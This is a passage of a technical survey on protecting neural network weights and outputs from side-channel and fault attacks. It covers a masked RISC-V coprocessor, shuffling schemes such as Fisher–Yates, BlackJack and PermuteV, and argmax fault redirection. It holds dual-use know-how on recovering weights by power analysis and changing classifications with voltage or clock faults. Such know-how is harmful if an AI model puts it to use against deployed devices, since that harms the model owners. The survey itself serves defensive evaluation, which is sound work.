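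| Serial port and host interface | 263 | 176 |
| Command decoder | 15 | 12 |
| Other | 143 | 9 |
| Total reported | 4,797 | 3,981 |

The parts add up to slightly less than the reported totals. The area overhead of masking is unknown because Dubey and colleagues did not build an unmasked version, and turning masking off in the program leaves all the masking circuits in place. The whole system, including the processor, uses 8,778 LUTs and flip-flops combined, compared with 10,644 for ModuloNET. Part of the difference may come from network size, since 64 inputs produce smaller sums than 784.

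To compare the coprocessor with earlier designs, Dubey and colleagues scaled its cycle count to a network with 784 inputs, 512 hidden neurons and 10 outputs. That network has 784 × 512 + 512 × 10 = 406,528 weights, 46.03 times as many as the one they measured, so the count rises from 10,150 cycles to about 467,000.

| Design | Cycles for the 784-512-10 network | Layer sizes set by |
|---|---|---|
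| BoMaNet | 420,000 | circuit |
| ModuloNET | 410,000 | circuit |
| RISC-V coprocessor | 467,000 | program |
| Masked software | 19.7 million | program |

By this estimate, the coprocessor needs 14% more cycles than ModuloNET and about 1/42 as many as masked software. The figures for all three hardware designs are extrapolations, and the four designs ran on different platforms. The scaling probably overstates the coprocessor's cycle count, because it also multiplies the 1,318 cycles of other work by 46. Some of that work, such as running the library's instructions, does not grow with the size of the layers. If none of it grew, the total would be about 408,000 cycles. Dubey and colleagues also list 400,000 cycles for the MIT chip, but they assumed one summation per cycle, and the chip can do eight.

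The software figure is the least certain. The 19.7 million cycles probably come from the desktop processor on which Athanasiou and colleagues ran their larger networks, because this network is too large for their microcontroller's memory, although Dubey and colleagues describe the software as a microcontroller design. That is 48 cycles per weight, while the masked arithmetic needs only four multiplications and four additions. Generating random numbers may account for much of the rest. On this network, reusing masks reduced the software's slowdown from 31.6 to 5.4 times. If the 19.7 million cycles are for separate masks, reuse would reduce them to about 3.4 million, and the coprocessor's advantage would shrink from 42 times to about 7.

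The two designs also perform different computations, since the software masks both weights and inputs and uses 32-bit numbers, while the coprocessor leaves the weights unmasked and allows only +1 and −1.

Running time also depends on clock speed. At the 10 MHz used for the leakage tests, 467,000 cycles take 47 milliseconds. A microcontroller running at 168 MHz would take 117 milliseconds for 19.7 million cycles, only 2.5 times as long. The coprocessor could probably run faster in a product, but Dubey and colleagues do not give its maximum clock speed.

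### Leakage tests

Dubey and colleagues tested the design on a Sakura-G, an FPGA board made for side-channel measurements. They first tried to extract weights by CPA, using images in which all but eight pixels were zero. The other 56 weights of each first-layer neuron then had no effect on its sum, so the number of weight combinations to test fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2⁸. For each combination, they predicted the neuron's activation and how many bits would flip when the circuit wrote that activation to memory.

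The correct combination stood out after 6,000 traces with masking off, but the attack still failed at 1 million with masking on. Each set of 6,000 traces covers eight inputs for all 64 neurons, because the circuit computes the neurons one after another. Without masking, eight sets, or 48,000 traces, might therefore be enough to recover all 4,096 first-layer weights, if every neuron leaks as much as the one attacked.

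They then ran TVLA on four configurations of the same network, with 1 million traces in each set.

| Configuration | Layers with masking off | Where t-scores exceeded ±4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | all | throughout the inference |
| C2 | none | input layer only |
| C3 | second hidden layer | input layer and second hidden layer |
| C4 | output layer | input layer and output layer |

C1 shows that the equipment can detect leakage from this circuit, so the low scores in the masked layers of the other configurations are meaningful. C3 and C4 show that the masking flag works for each layer separately. In C3, the scores rose during the unmasked second hidden layer and fell back below the threshold in the masked output layer.

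The input layer failed the leakage test even with masking on. Dubey and colleagues explain that the circuit loads each unmasked pixel just before splitting it into shares, so the power use depends on the image. BoMaNet leaked in the same place, and that leak alone reveals nothing about the weights. They repeated the test with shares prepared in advance and report that the result confirmed their explanation.

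Because the shares were prepared in advance, the repeated test did not cover the splitting step. It found no leakage in the later steps, but the splitting step may also leak information about the weights. The security proof for ModuloNET's weighted sums has the same gap, because Dubey, Ahmad and colleagues assume that the attacker cannot probe the circuit that combines each pixel with a random number and a weight. They note that such assumptions are common in work on masking. A t-test comparing fixed weights with random weights on the same images would check the splitting step directly.

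Dubey and colleagues claim only first-order security and do not report a second-order test. A second-order attack should succeed with enough traces, because the design uses only two shares. The attack may also be fairly simple, since the two MAC units process both shares of an input in the same cycle. An attacker could square the readings from that cycle, as in the second-order attack on MaskedNet, but the number of traces this would take is unknown.

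The average power traces also reveal the structure of the network. The two hidden layers appear as distinct bands, which are stronger with masking on because the random number generators and both MAC units are active. An attacker can count the layers, estimate each layer's size from its duration, and probably see which ones are masked. The paper treats the architecture as known, so this does not contradict its claims, but a company that wants to hide its architecture would need another defence.

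### What an unmasked layer exposes

Dubey and colleagues give two reasons for letting the programmer leave some layers unmasked. First, companies often retrain only some layers of a public network. The weights of the other layers are public, so masking them wastes time and energy. Second, some cryptography designers already mask only the first and last rounds of the AES cipher because those are the easiest to attack.

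The comparison with AES is weak. After a few rounds of AES, each bit depends on the whole key, so an attacker who guesses only part of the key cannot predict the bit. In a neural network, the attacker can set pixels to zero so that a first-layer activation depends on as few as eight weights.

This creates a risk for masked layers that come before an unmasked one. In configuration C3, the first hidden layer is masked and the second is not. To compute the second layer, the circuit XORs the shares of the first layer's activations, which recovers the plain bits. Dubey and colleagues predicted these same activations in their CPA. An attacker could run that attack on the second layer's part of the trace and recover the first layer's weights despite the masking. Each of the 64 neurons in the second layer uses every activation, so a single trace would contain 64 chances to observe each one.

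Dubey and colleagues did not test this attack. They ran CPA only on the fully masked and fully unmasked designs. The high t-scores in C3 show that the second layer leaks, but not which weights an attacker could recover. Still, the possibility of this attack suggests that programmers should mask any layer that follows a secret one, even if that layer's own weights are public. Public layers at the start of a network can safely run unmasked, because the attacker can compute their activations anyway.

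This rule fits the most common kind of retraining, which keeps the early layers of a public network and replaces the last ones. It also limits how much time selective masking can save. In the test network, leaving the second hidden layer unmasked would save about 2,000 of the 10,150 cycles but would expose the first. In the 784-512-10 network, the first layer contains 99% of the weights. If that layer is secret, the whole network has to be masked, although unmasking the output layer would save only about 0.5% of the time.

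### Trusting the program

The design assumes that the device runs only authenticated programs. The model's owner either writes the program or checks a third party's source code and issues a token that allows the program to be loaded. Dubey and colleagues leave enforcement to a separate mechanism, such as secure boot, which checks a program's signature before running it.

Without this check, masking would not protect the weights. An attacker who could load a program could run the network with every masking flag set to 0 and extract the weights by CPA, as on an unprotected device. They could also do it without a probe, by loading a short program that reads the weights from the memory the processor shares with the coprocessor and sends them out through the serial port. In a product, the serial port also needs protection, because its interface circuit turns incoming messages into commands to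 read and write addresses.

An honest programmer could also turn off protection for a layer by mistake, with a single wrong argument. The network would still give correct answers, so ordinary testing would not reveal the error. An attacker could also target the flag with a fault attack, disturbing the clock or firing a laser at the chip to change a stored value. Changing one bit could disable masking for a layer. Dubey and colleagues exclude fault attacks from their threat model.

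The weights are unmasked in memory, on the shared bus and in the masked unit. Dubey and Aysu say this exposes them to template attacks, also called profiled attacks, but not to ordinary CPA. CPA needs a value that changes predictably from trace to trace, and the weights on the bus are the same in every trace. A profiled attacker could learn something from them, though perhaps not much. The circuit reads 32 binary weights at a time. An attacker who learned exactly how many were ones (the Hamming weight) would gain only about 3.5 bits of information on average, and would still have hundreds of millions of combinations to consider for a typical group. Real chips leak more than the Hamming weight because each wire has slightly different electrical properties, so 3.5 bits is a minimum.

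The coprocessor also uses ModuloNET's converter from Boolean to arithmetic shares. Dubey, Ahmad and colleagues proved the converter secure only in the ordinary probing model and suggested replacing it with a glitch-resistant version where stronger guarantees are needed. The converter leaked when Mehta and colleagues rebuilt ModuloNET. Tests on the coprocessor found no leakage in the masked hidden layers, where the converter operates, but they covered only one circuit layout on one FPGA.

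Dubey and Aysu later had the design manufactured as a custom chip in SkyWater's old and inexpensive 130-nanometre process. It occupies 10 square millimetres, including eight memory blocks of 2 kilobytes each. They received the chips shortly before submitting their paper, so it gives no measurements of the chips' speed, energy use or leakage. The memory can hold the test network, whose weights take up about 1.1 kilobytes, but not the 784-512-10 network in the speed comparison, whose weights alone need about 51 kilobytes.

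### Wider weights and convolutions

The version that Dubey and colleagues measured is as programmable as a microcontroller only in the number and size of the layers, although they make the claim without this limit. A microcontroller can run any type of layer, but the five instructions support only fully connected layers (where every neuron uses all the outputs of the previous layer) with binary weights. Convolutional layers would at least need new hardware to select the right pixels for each position of the kernel.

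The paper describes how to extend the masked unit to 8-bit weights and convolutions. The weighted sums would still use arithmetic shares, with a multiplier for each share. The circuit would then convert each sum to Boolean shares for ReLU, which with modular arithmetic becomes:

ReLU(x) = 0 if x ≥ K/2, and x otherwise

Here K is the modulus, and the top bit of the sum shows whether it is negative, as in ModuloNET. The circuit inverts that bit and combines it with each of the other bits in a masked AND gate, which leaves a positive sum unchanged and sets a negative sum to zero. For max pooling, a masked comparator finds the larger of two values and a masked selector keeps it.

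Dubey and colleagues did not report area, speed or leakage for this extension, but its overhead is likely to be higher than for binary weights. A binarized network needs only the sign of each sum, and converts a single bit back to arithmetic shares for the next layer. An 8-bit network has to convert the whole sum to Boolean shares and the whole activation back to arithmetic shares. ReLU on a 15-bit sum would also need 14 masked AND gates, each with a fresh random bit, and products of 8-bit numbers would make the sums wider than 15 bits. The difference is even larger for max pooling, because the maximum of several bits is their OR, which takes one masked gate per value, while 8-bit values need a full masked comparison.

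The description also leaves out how to shrink a wide sum to 8 bits for the next layer. This step caused rare but serious errors in masked software. It should be easier here because ReLU produces Boolean shares. Dropping the low bits of each share always gives the right result, since XOR has no carries.

The closest existing hardware is a masked convolutional version of ModuloNET by Dubey, Ahmad and colleagues. Its network has one convolutional layer, one max-pooling layer, two fully connected layers and an output layer, all binarized. The masked gate for max pooling takes an extra cycle, which would halve the speed of that step, so the circuit works on two pooling windows at once, much as BoMaNet rotates through its neurons. The network is small, partly because a larger one would not fit on their FPGA. The design demonstrates masked convolution in a fixed circuit, but not under program control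 or with 8-bit weights.

### Masking inside the processor

The coprocessor handles a whole layer with each instruction. A processor could instead mask the operands of each ordinary instruction, which would support many more kinds of program. *CryptRISC* (Srivastava, Porwal and Basu, 2026) takes this approach for ciphers and hash functions. It extends CVA6, an open 64-bit RISC-V processor, with the standard RISC-V instructions for cryptography.

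When CryptRISC decodes one of these instructions, a lookup table identifies the kind of arithmetic it uses and selects a suitable type of masking. Bitwise logic gets Boolean masking and modular addition gets arithmetic masking. A masking unit then takes each operand x from the processor's registers and replaces it with

x′ = A·x + B

where A and B are constants or random numbers, depending on the type of masking. With A = 1 and a random B, the formula gives arithmetic masking, or Boolean masking if the addition is XOR. For AES instructions, A is random too. The program contains no masking flags, so a programmer cannot forget to set one.

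The processor reportedly grows by only 1.86% in LUTs, including the circuits for the cryptographic instructions. The masking logic alone takes 256 LUTs. The percentage is small partly because CVA6 is large, at more than 72,000 LUTs. Programs run about 10% to 13% slower with the masked instructions than with unmasked versions. Srivastava and colleagues attribute this slowdown to masking, although they also say that the masking unit adds no delay.

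The security evidence for this design is much weaker than for the coprocessor. Srivastava and colleagues collected 4,000 traces for each instruction, run in isolation, and found t-scores mostly within ±2. The unmasked processor they use for comparison needed 4,896 to 5,209 traces to show a leak, so 4,000 traces would have been too few to detect a leak even there. A test with a million traces could detect leaks about 16 times fainter than a test with 4,000.

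The circuit that carries out each cryptographic instruction is unchanged and processes a masked operand as if it were an ordinary one. Srivastava and colleagues do not explain how the processor then recovers the correct result. Processing masked values this way would be a serious problem for a neural network. Suppose a sum is −5, stored as 251 with modulus 256, and the mask is 100. The masked value wraps to 95. An ordinary ReLU circuit treats 95 as positive and leaves it unchanged, so subtracting the mask gives −5 instead of 0.

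Multiplication is easier, because (x + r)·w = xw + rw. The processor can multiply the masked input by the weight and later subtract rw, but computing rw doubles the number of multiplications. The coprocessor does the same work with its two MAC units. Its masked unit needs 2,883 LUTs because computing correctly on a masked operand takes much more hardware than masking it.

The other difficulty is that intermediate values can be exposed between instructions. CryptRISC's masking unit receives its operands unmasked from the processor's registers. If a network ran this way with one instruction per MAC operation, the running sum would return to those registers after every operation, more than 400,000 times for the 784-512-10 network. These partial sums are the values an attacker predicts in CPA. Instructions that cover a whole layer avoid this exposure because the sums never leave the masked unit.

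CryptRISC's automatic choice of masking would be more useful in a neural network processor. The hardware could select arithmetic masking for MAC operations and Boolean masking for ReLU and max pooling, without relying on the programmer. The command decoder in Dubey and colleagues' coprocessor could keep masking on by default and block any command to turn it off for a layer that follows a masked one.

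## Shuffling the order of multiplications, in software and in hardware

A sum does not depend on the order of its terms, so a program can compute a neuron's products in a new random order for each inference. Floating-point sums may differ in the last digits because each addition rounds. The program can also shuffle the order in which it computes the neurons within a layer.

Brosch, Probst and Sigl, in *Counteract Side-Channel Analysis of Neural Networks by Shuffling*, did both on a microcontroller. They estimated that an attack on a small network with layers of 15, 10 and 10 neurons would need about 47 million measurements, and concluded that a commonly used network could no longer be attacked in a reasonable time. That conclusion depends on how well the attacker combines the measurements and on the order staying secret.

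### How shuffling raises the number of traces

Suppose a neuron has N inputs and the attacker runs CPA on one time slot. If the order is fully random, the slot contains the target product in only one trace out of N on average, and an unrelated product in the rest. The correlation ρ for the correct weight therefore falls to about 1/N of its unshuffled value. The number of traces needed is roughly proportional to 1/ρ², so it rises by a factor of about N². For 784 inputs that factor is 614,656, so an attack that took 200 traces without shuffling would take about 123 million with it.

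The attacker can do much better by adding up the readings from all N slots. The total always includes the target product's full signal, but it also includes the noise of N slots, which makes the noise's standard deviation √N times as large. Rivain, Prouff and Doget prove in *Higher-Order Masking and Shuffling for Software Implementations of Block Ciphers* that the correlation then falls only by a factor of √N. For 784 inputs that factor is 28, so the attack needs 784 times as many traces, or about 157,000 in the example.

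The proof assumes that the other slots vary independently of the target. An attacker who keeps the other inputs fixed may need even fewer traces, because the other products then contribute nearly the same amount to every total. Setting those inputs to zero makes the attack easier still, and Brosch and colleagues added a countermeasure against that.

Profiled attackers can also weigh each slot by how likely it is to contain the target. Against them, shuffling raises the number of traces needed only in proportion to N, and only if there is enough noise to hide the order itself, according to Azouaoui, Bronchain and colleagues in *Bitslice Masking and Improved Shuffling*. In *Shuffling Against Side-Channel Attacks*, Veyrat-Charvillon, Medwed and colleagues describe shuffling as amplifying noise but not creating it. They also tested a method with less overhead, which starts at a random position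 and continues in the usual order. The masked accelerator of Dubey and colleagues uses this method for its neurons. On an 8-bit microcontroller running AES, it was as easy to attack as no shuffling. With 16 operations, it allows only 16 orders, compared with about 21 trillion for a full shuffle, so an attacker can check all 16 against the leakage of the positions.

### The Fisher–Yates algorithm

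To shuffle fully, a program needs a list of the positions 0 to N − 1 in random order. The usual method is the Fisher–Yates algorithm, which starts with the list in its normal order and works backwards from the last place:

1. For place i, draw a random number r.
2. Compute j = r mod (i + 1), the remainder when r is divided by i + 1. It lies between 0 and i.
3. Swap the entries in places i and j, and move on to place i − 1. Stop after place 1.

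Here is a run for four inputs, with the random numbers 10, 7 and 4.

| Place i | j | List after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 mod 4 = 2 | 0, 1, 3, 2 |
| 2 | 7 mod 3 = 1 | 0, 3, 1, 2 |
| 1 | 4 mod 2 = 0 | 3, 0, 1, 2 |

The program then multiplies input 3 by its weight, followed by inputs 0, 1 and 2. All 24 orders are equally likely if every j is uniform. *A Statistical Verification Method of Random Permutations for Hiding Countermeasure* (2023) warns that low-quality or short random numbers can bias the choice. For example, if r has 8 bits and the list has 100 entries, each remainder from 0 to 55 comes up for three values of r, and each of the others for only two.

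Such a bias is probably minor compared with leakage. Veyrat-Charvillon and colleagues measured a simplified, slightly biased version of the algorithm on lists of three to nine entries. Its distance from a uniform choice was about four to six times smaller than the distance caused by leaking the Hamming weight of a single entry.

### Reading the order from the division

*BLACKJACK* (Ganesan, Fishkin and colleagues, 2023) showed that an attacker can recover the whole order from the second step. The target was an Arm Cortex-M0+, which does division in software, and the time this takes varies. The division routine repeatedly shifts and subtracts, so its power use also depends on the two numbers being divided.

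The attacker already knows the divisor i + 1, because it counts down from N to 2 and N is visible in the trace as the number of multiplications per neuron, so only the random number r is missing. Ganesan and colleagues measured how long each division took by finding where the code after it began. They then passed the trace to a classifier trained on divisions with the same divisor and duration, which identified r with 100% accuracy from a single trace. One trace is enough because a software division lasts many cycles and leaks in each, whereas a multiplication lasts one cycle and needs many traces to attack.

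In the example above, the attacker would read off 10, 7 and 4, repeat the swaps and recover the order 3, 0, 1, 2. They could then cut each trace into pieces, put the pieces back in the normal order and run CPA as usual. Ganesan and colleagues conclude that shuffling in software with this algorithm adds no security.

Other steps also leak information about the order, so a repair that removes only the division may still let an attacker recover it. *Secret Key Recovery Attacks on Masked and Shuffled Implementations* (2022) describes an attack on Saber, a post-quantum encryption scheme, that recovers the Fisher–Yates indexes directly. The attack extracted the key from 4,608 traces, about a thirteenth of what an earlier attack needed. The program also handles the order again whenever it uses an entry of the list to fetch data. Veyrat-Charvillon and colleagues found that even small differences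 in power use between registers give some information about which operation is running.

### BlackJack replaces the list with counters

BlackJack, the hardware that Ganesan and colleagues propose, is a functional unit, a block inside the processor that carries out particular instructions. It splits the positions into equal ranges called bins, each with its own counter, and needs neither a division operation nor a stored list. With ten weights and two bins, the counters start at 0 and 5. A random bit selects a bin, and the unit outputs that bin's counter, then increases it by one. If the random bits select bins 1, 0, 0 and 1, the order begins 5, 0, 1, 6. The number of bins is always a power of two, so random bits can select one directly. When a bin has no positions left, a small circuit picks the nearest one that does.

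The proposed design has 16 bins and four copies of the counters, so that it can shuffle nested loops. A fully connected layer uses two copies, one for its neurons and one for the weights in each neuron. Software controls the unit through an instruction-set extension with two instructions, one that loads the counters before a layer begins and one that returns the next position. Choosing a position takes three cycles, but the program takes about seven cycles per product, so the next position is ready when the program requests it.

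The shuffling unit, including a random number generator, adds 2.46% to the area of an M0+ system and 3.28% to its power. Storing a full shuffled list on the chip would have added 61% to the area. Running time rose by an average of 0.56% over seven models, compared with 101% for software shuffling. These figures come from circuit synthesis for a 65-nanometre process and a cycle-accurate simulator, not from a manufactured chip. *Secure and Private Machine Learning in Hardware* (Ganesan, 2024) presents hardware shuffling under the name FARO, with area, latency and power overheads below 5%.

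The security claims are much less certain than the costs. Ganesan and colleagues calculate that recovering the weights of one neuron with 64 fully shuffled weights would take 4 × 10⁷⁸ years at 1,000 traces a second. This assumes the attacker needs traces for all 64! possible orders, but CPA can work without knowing the order if the target product falls in the chosen slot often enough to stand out from the noise. The unshuffled attack took 100 traces, so by the N² rule the shuffled one would take about 410,000, or about seven minutes at the same rate.

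The bins make some weights even easier to attack, because positions within a bin always come out in the same order. With 16 bins, position 0 comes first in one run out of 16, however many inputs the neuron has. CPA on the first slot would then need about 256 times as many traces as without shuffling. If the neurons are shuffled in the same way, attacking the first weight of the first neuron would need about 65,000 times as many, which would take just under two hours to collect at 1,000 traces a second. Weights further into a bin are harder to attack, because their position varies more.

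The experiments used too few traces to test these estimates. Without shuffling, CPA found 16 weights after about 30 traces. The N² rule predicts about 7,700 traces with a full shuffle, but Ganesan and colleagues stopped at 1,000. A digit recogniser rebuilt from the wrongly recovered weights was 11.7% accurate, close to guessing, compared with 92.9% for the original. So the ordinary attack fails with 1,000 traces, but the experiments don't show how many it would need.

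The processor in these experiments did not contain BlackJack either. Ganesan and colleagues calculated random orders in advance and loaded them before recording the traces. They checked BlackJack's circuit description with CocoAlma, a formal verification tool that accounts for glitches, and found no leaks. That check did not cover the rest of the processor, where each position BlackJack outputs goes into an ordinary register and then becomes part of a memory address, and may leak as it does in software.

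### Hiding the remainder in software

BlackJack requires a new chip. *Make Shuffling Great Again*, by Puškáč, Benovič, Breier and Hou, instead changes the way Fisher–Yates computes its remainders, so it works on existing microcontrollers. For each divisor n, the program stores two secret numbers. The first, s, has no common factor with n. The second, u, is its inverse, which means that s × u leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by n. The program computes j in two steps, with two random numbers r and r′:

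t = (rs + r′n) mod n

j = tu mod n

The secret numbers s and u cancel, so j is still r mod n. Suppose n is 10, s is 3, u is 7, r is 14 and r′ is 5. The first step divides 42 + 50 = 92 by 10, which leaves t = 2. The second step computes 2 × 7 = 14 and divides by 10 again, which leaves j = 4, the same as r mod 10. An attacker who reads the first division learns 92 and 2, but not 4. The extra term r′n does not change the remainder, but without it an attacker could find s as the common factor of many dividends.

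The second step must also avoid division, so it uses Blakely's method for modular multiplication. The program goes through the binary digits of t from left to right. At each digit it doubles a running result, adds u if the digit is 1, and subtracts n up to twice to bring the result back below n. For t = 2, which is 10 in binary, the result is first 7 and then 14, which is reduced to 4.

The protected shuffle has an overhead of 2.48 times for 100 inputs and 3.38 times for 1,000, relative to the ordinary algorithm. But shuffling takes little of the total time, because its work grows with the number of inputs, while the number of multiplications grows with inputs times neurons. In a two-layer network, protecting the shuffle adds 4% to the running time of a shuffled program with 100 neurons per layer, and 0.49% with 1,000. The protected program is 4% to 10% slower than one that does not shuffle.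 The two secret arrays each have two fewer entries than the largest layer has neurons. For 784 inputs, that is 1,564 numbers in total, or about 3 kilobytes at two bytes each.

Ganesan and colleagues measured a far larger slowdown for software shuffling, partly because their program draws a new order for every neuron. Puškáč and colleagues draw one order per layer and use it for every neuron in that layer. This saves time but may help an attacker, since each input then occupies the same slot in every neuron. Averaging over the neurons in a single trace could reveal that slot.

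They tested the repair on a Cortex-M4 with a network of 7, 5, 4 and 3 neurons. Without shuffling, CPA recovered a weight of 1.43 after a few hundred traces. With shuffling, it recovered only the sign, even with 50,000 traces. This protection is stronger than the N² rule predicts, since seven slots should raise the requirement to only about 10,000 to 25,000 traces. One possible reason is that the running sum carries the target product into later slots, where it may favour wrong candidates. The attack by Mikulec and colleagues, which combines two points in each trace, was more successful against a shuffled neuron.

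The test measured the effect of shuffling, not of the repair, because the attack never tried to recover the order. Ordinary Fisher–Yates would probably have passed as well. The case for the repair therefore rests on a written argument, which has a gap. Puškáč and colleagues accept that the attacker may learn t, and estimate that guessing all the secret numbers for 20 inputs would take about 2²⁰ years. But the secret numbers stay the same from run to run, so equal values of t give equal values of j. The first swap alone decides which product comes last. An attacker could therefore group the traces by the first t, and the same product would come last in every trace within a group. CPA on the last slot would then work without guessing the secret numbers, and for 20 inputs it would need only about 20 times as many traces as an attack on an unshuffled program.

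Drawing new secret numbers for every inference would close this gap but take more time. The conditional subtractions in Blakely's method also depend on the secret u, so they could leak through timing, as a branching ReLU does. The swap still uses j unmasked.

| | BlackJack | Protected Fisher–Yates |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware needed | new unit in the processor | none |
| Slowdown over unshuffled code | 0.56% on average | 4% to 10% |
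| Other costs | 2.46% area, 3.28% power | two secret arrays in memory |
| Order of weights changes | for every neuron | for every layer |
| Attack on a physical chip | up to 1,000 traces, orders prepared in advance | up to 50,000 traces, order recovery not attempted |

### Shuffling the final choice of class

Shuffling can also protect the final argmax. A typical program checks the scores in order, stores the highest so far, and runs extra instructions to update the result each time it finds a higher one. Wu, Wu and colleagues, in *Cracking the AI Nut*, saw these updates in the power trace of an STM32F407 microcontroller running a digit recogniser. If the last update comes at the eighth score, the network has chosen the digit 7. They countered this by shuffling the order of the scores with Fisher–Yates.

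An attacker can also use the same pattern to change the network's answer. In a voltage fault attack, the attacker briefly disturbs the chip's power supply so that it executes an instruction wrongly. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Shuffled-ArgMax*, used power traces to time two such faults per inference and could change the result to any of the other nine digits. To turn a 7 into a 4, for example, the attacker may have to force an update at 4 and suppress the one at 7, which could explain the need for two faults. Malik, Aydin and Aysu (2025), in *Precision Strike*, changed the output of a network on an FPGA by disturbing the clock once during argmax, so attacks on argmax are not limited to microcontrollers.

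Shuffled-ArgMax reads the scores in random order, checks that the loop has run correctly and verifies the decision a second time. Under the same attack settings, it reduced the success rate of targeted redirection from 56.92% to 0% and increased total running time only slightly. The two checks probably contributed to this result. With random order alone, two faults timed at random would still succeed about once in 90 attempts if the attack must hit two particular classes out of ten.

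Shuffling argmax protects the network's decision from faults, but the earlier layers run as usual, so an attacker can still recover their weights by CPA. Shuffling the multiplications does not stop a fault in argmax. The attacker also has less time to work out the order in argmax than in the multiplications. An attacker after the weights can record traces and undo the shuffle weeks later, but a fault has to hit the right moment in the same run, so the attacker would have to recover the order before argmax finishes.

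## Processor cores that reorder instructions or loop iterations

A processor can also randomise its own work, so programmers don't have to add a shuffle to every layer. Three designs do this on Ibex, an open RISC-V core. Secure Ibex inserts useless instructions at random moments, ShuffleV changes the order of instructions, and PermuteV changes the order of loop iterations. Secure Ibex and ShuffleV run existing programs unchanged. PermuteV needs a modified compiler, but it adds much less hardware than ShuffleV and should barely slow the program.

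Ibex is a small 32-bit processor that executes instructions one at a time, in program order. lowRISC, which maintains Ibex, describes it as the main processor of the OpenTitan security chip.

### Dummy instructions in Secure Ibex

lowRISC's *ibex_dummy_instr*, the source code for the dummy instructions, shows how they work. A pseudo-random generator sets a threshold, and a counter tracks the real instructions since the last dummy. When the counter reaches the threshold, the core inserts an addition, an AND, a multiplication or a division on two randomly chosen registers. It sends the result to register x0, which always holds zero in RISC-V, so the dummy leaves the program's data unchanged.

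According to Ibex's *Security Features*, software can set the longest gap between dummy instructions to 4, 8, 16 or 32 real instructions, and can reseed the generator with true random numbers to make the gaps harder to predict. OpenTitan's *Hardware Interfaces* lists dummy instructions and a mode that makes instruction timing independent of the data among the chip's countermeasures.

In *ShuffleV*, Narkthong, Luo and Xu (2025) tested this protection on an FPGA with a program that multiplies five inputs by five secret weights and adds up the products. The program took 37% longer on average at an interval of 16, and 61% longer at an interval of 8. Most of the delay comes from the dummy divisions, which take up to 37 cycles each, while the other dummy instructions take one or two. If all four types are equally common, divisions could account for about 90% of the added cycles.

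The divisions also help the attacker. Narkthong and colleagues found that the trace lengths fell into a few separate clusters, probably because each extra division lengthens a trace by a similar amount. They kept only traces of nearly equal length, which were aligned well enough for ordinary CPA. The attack recovered all five weights with 10,000 to 37,000 traces, compared with 150 to 670 on the unprotected core. These counts appear to exclude the discarded traces, so an attacker would need to collect somewhat more.

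### ShuffleV's instruction buffer

Changing the order of a program's instructions, which random delays leave intact, is an older idea. In *An Architecture-Independent Instruction Shuffler to Protect against Side-Channel Attacks*, Bayrak, Velickovic and Ienne (2012) placed a shuffling unit between a processor and its instruction memory. The unit added about 2% to the area and made a power attack on AES software over 360 times harder. But the developer or a special compiler had to mark the blocks of instructions that could change places. ShuffleV finds them in hardware while the program runs.

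The core fetches instructions into a buffer, usually with four slots, and executes a random one that is ready. It then refills the empty slot. Each slot has a bit for every other slot, which shows whether its instruction has to wait for the one stored there.

Suppose the buffer holds the main steps of a MAC loop: load a pixel, load a weight, multiply them, and add the product to the running sum. Only the two loads are ready, because the multiplication needs both values and the addition needs the product. The core picks one of the loads at random, say the weight load, and fetches the next instruction, which moves the pixel pointer to the next pixel. It can now choose between loading the pixel and moving the pointer.

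Moving the pointer first would normally overwrite the address that the pixel load still needs. ShuffleV prevents this with register renaming, a technique from larger processors. The core has more physical registers than the program can name. It writes each new result to a free one, so the old address stays in its register until the load has used it.

Loads and stores need another check, because two instructions can reach the same memory address through different registers. The simplest version of ShuffleV keeps all loads and stores in order. A more elaborate version can swap two loads if no store is waiting, and can swap a load and a store if they use the same base address and their offsets do not overlap. Instructions that synchronise memory or change the processor's settings always stay in place.

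To choose an instruction, the core draws a random place in the buffer and takes the nearest entry that is ready. This needs little hardware, but the core doesn't choose all ready instructions equally often. If only places 0 and 1 out of four are ready, the draws 1, 2 and 3 all lead to place 1, so the core chooses it three times out of four.

ShuffleV's more important limit is that it cannot reorder the running sum, because each addition depends on the previous total. It always adds the products in the program's original order, so the totals an attacker would predict for CPA still appear in every run, shifted by a few cycles.

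Reordering could also weaken masked software. ShuffleV checks only that a new order gives the correct result, so it might move operations on two shares of a secret next to each other. Developers can turn shuffling off with a control bit, and would probably need to do so for masked code.

### Six options for reducing stalls

Branches cause most of ShuffleV's delays. The core cannot determine which instruction follows a branch until it has executed the branch, so the buffer empties and the core has to stop and refill it. Narkthong and colleagues offer six options to reduce this and other delays.

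| Option | What it does |
|---|---|
| M | compares the addresses of loads and stores, so that more of them can change places |
| J | calculates the target of a direct jump immediately, so that fetching can continue |
| B | predicts the outcome of a branch and continues from there |
| R | remembers where functions return to, so that fetching can continue after a return |
| C | extends B to several unresolved branches at once |
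| F | executes a waiting branch or jump as soon as it is ready |

With option B, the core saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of its registers and buffer, and restores it if the prediction was wrong. Restoring the checkpoint does not undo writes to memory. Suppose a load and a later store to the same address are both waiting when the core saves the checkpoint. If both execute and the prediction was wrong, the load runs again and reads the new value instead of the old one. The core therefore waits until the buffer contains no such pair before it saves a checkpoint.

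The options affect security as well as speed. In a small test network, the basic version with four places had only one instruction ready in 29% of cycles, so it could not choose between instructions then. Options M, J and B together reduced that figure to 8%. With them, the whole test system used 35.8% more LUTs than with Ibex, compared with 22.7% more for the basic version. Option F needs almost no extra hardware, but always executing branches first makes the order less random. Narkthong and colleagues ran their attacks on the version with option F and four places.

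### PermuteV's loop index generator

On every pass through a loop, ShuffleV's hardware must recheck which instructions are independent, and it checks only four at a time. A compiler can examine the whole loop once, before the program runs. *PermuteV* (Narkthong and Xu, 2025) uses a compiler to find loops whose iterations can run in any order, so the hardware only has to supply the order.

A small circuit, the loop index generator, does this in blocks. For a loop with N iterations and a block size of B, it works as follows:

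1. Draw a random starting point, the offset, between 0 and N − 1.
2. Put the numbers 0 to B − 1 in random order.
3. Add the offset to each number and take the remainder after division by N. The results are the next B iterations to run.
4. Increase the offset by B and return to step 2, until all N iterations have run.

With N = 16, a block size of 4, an offset of 3 and a first random order of 2, 0, 3, 1, the core starts with iterations 5, 3, 6 and 4. The next block contains iterations 7–10 in a new random order, followed by 11–14. The last block wraps round and contains 15, 0, 1 and 2. If N is not a multiple of the block size, the incomplete last block runs in its normal order.

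The blocks keep the circuit small, because it only has to shuffle four or eight numbers. They also keep memory accesses close together, which would help on a processor with a cache. Ganesan and colleagues note that earlier hardware shufflers could handle only a power-of-two number of items. In PermuteV, only the block size must be a power of two, and the loop can have any length.

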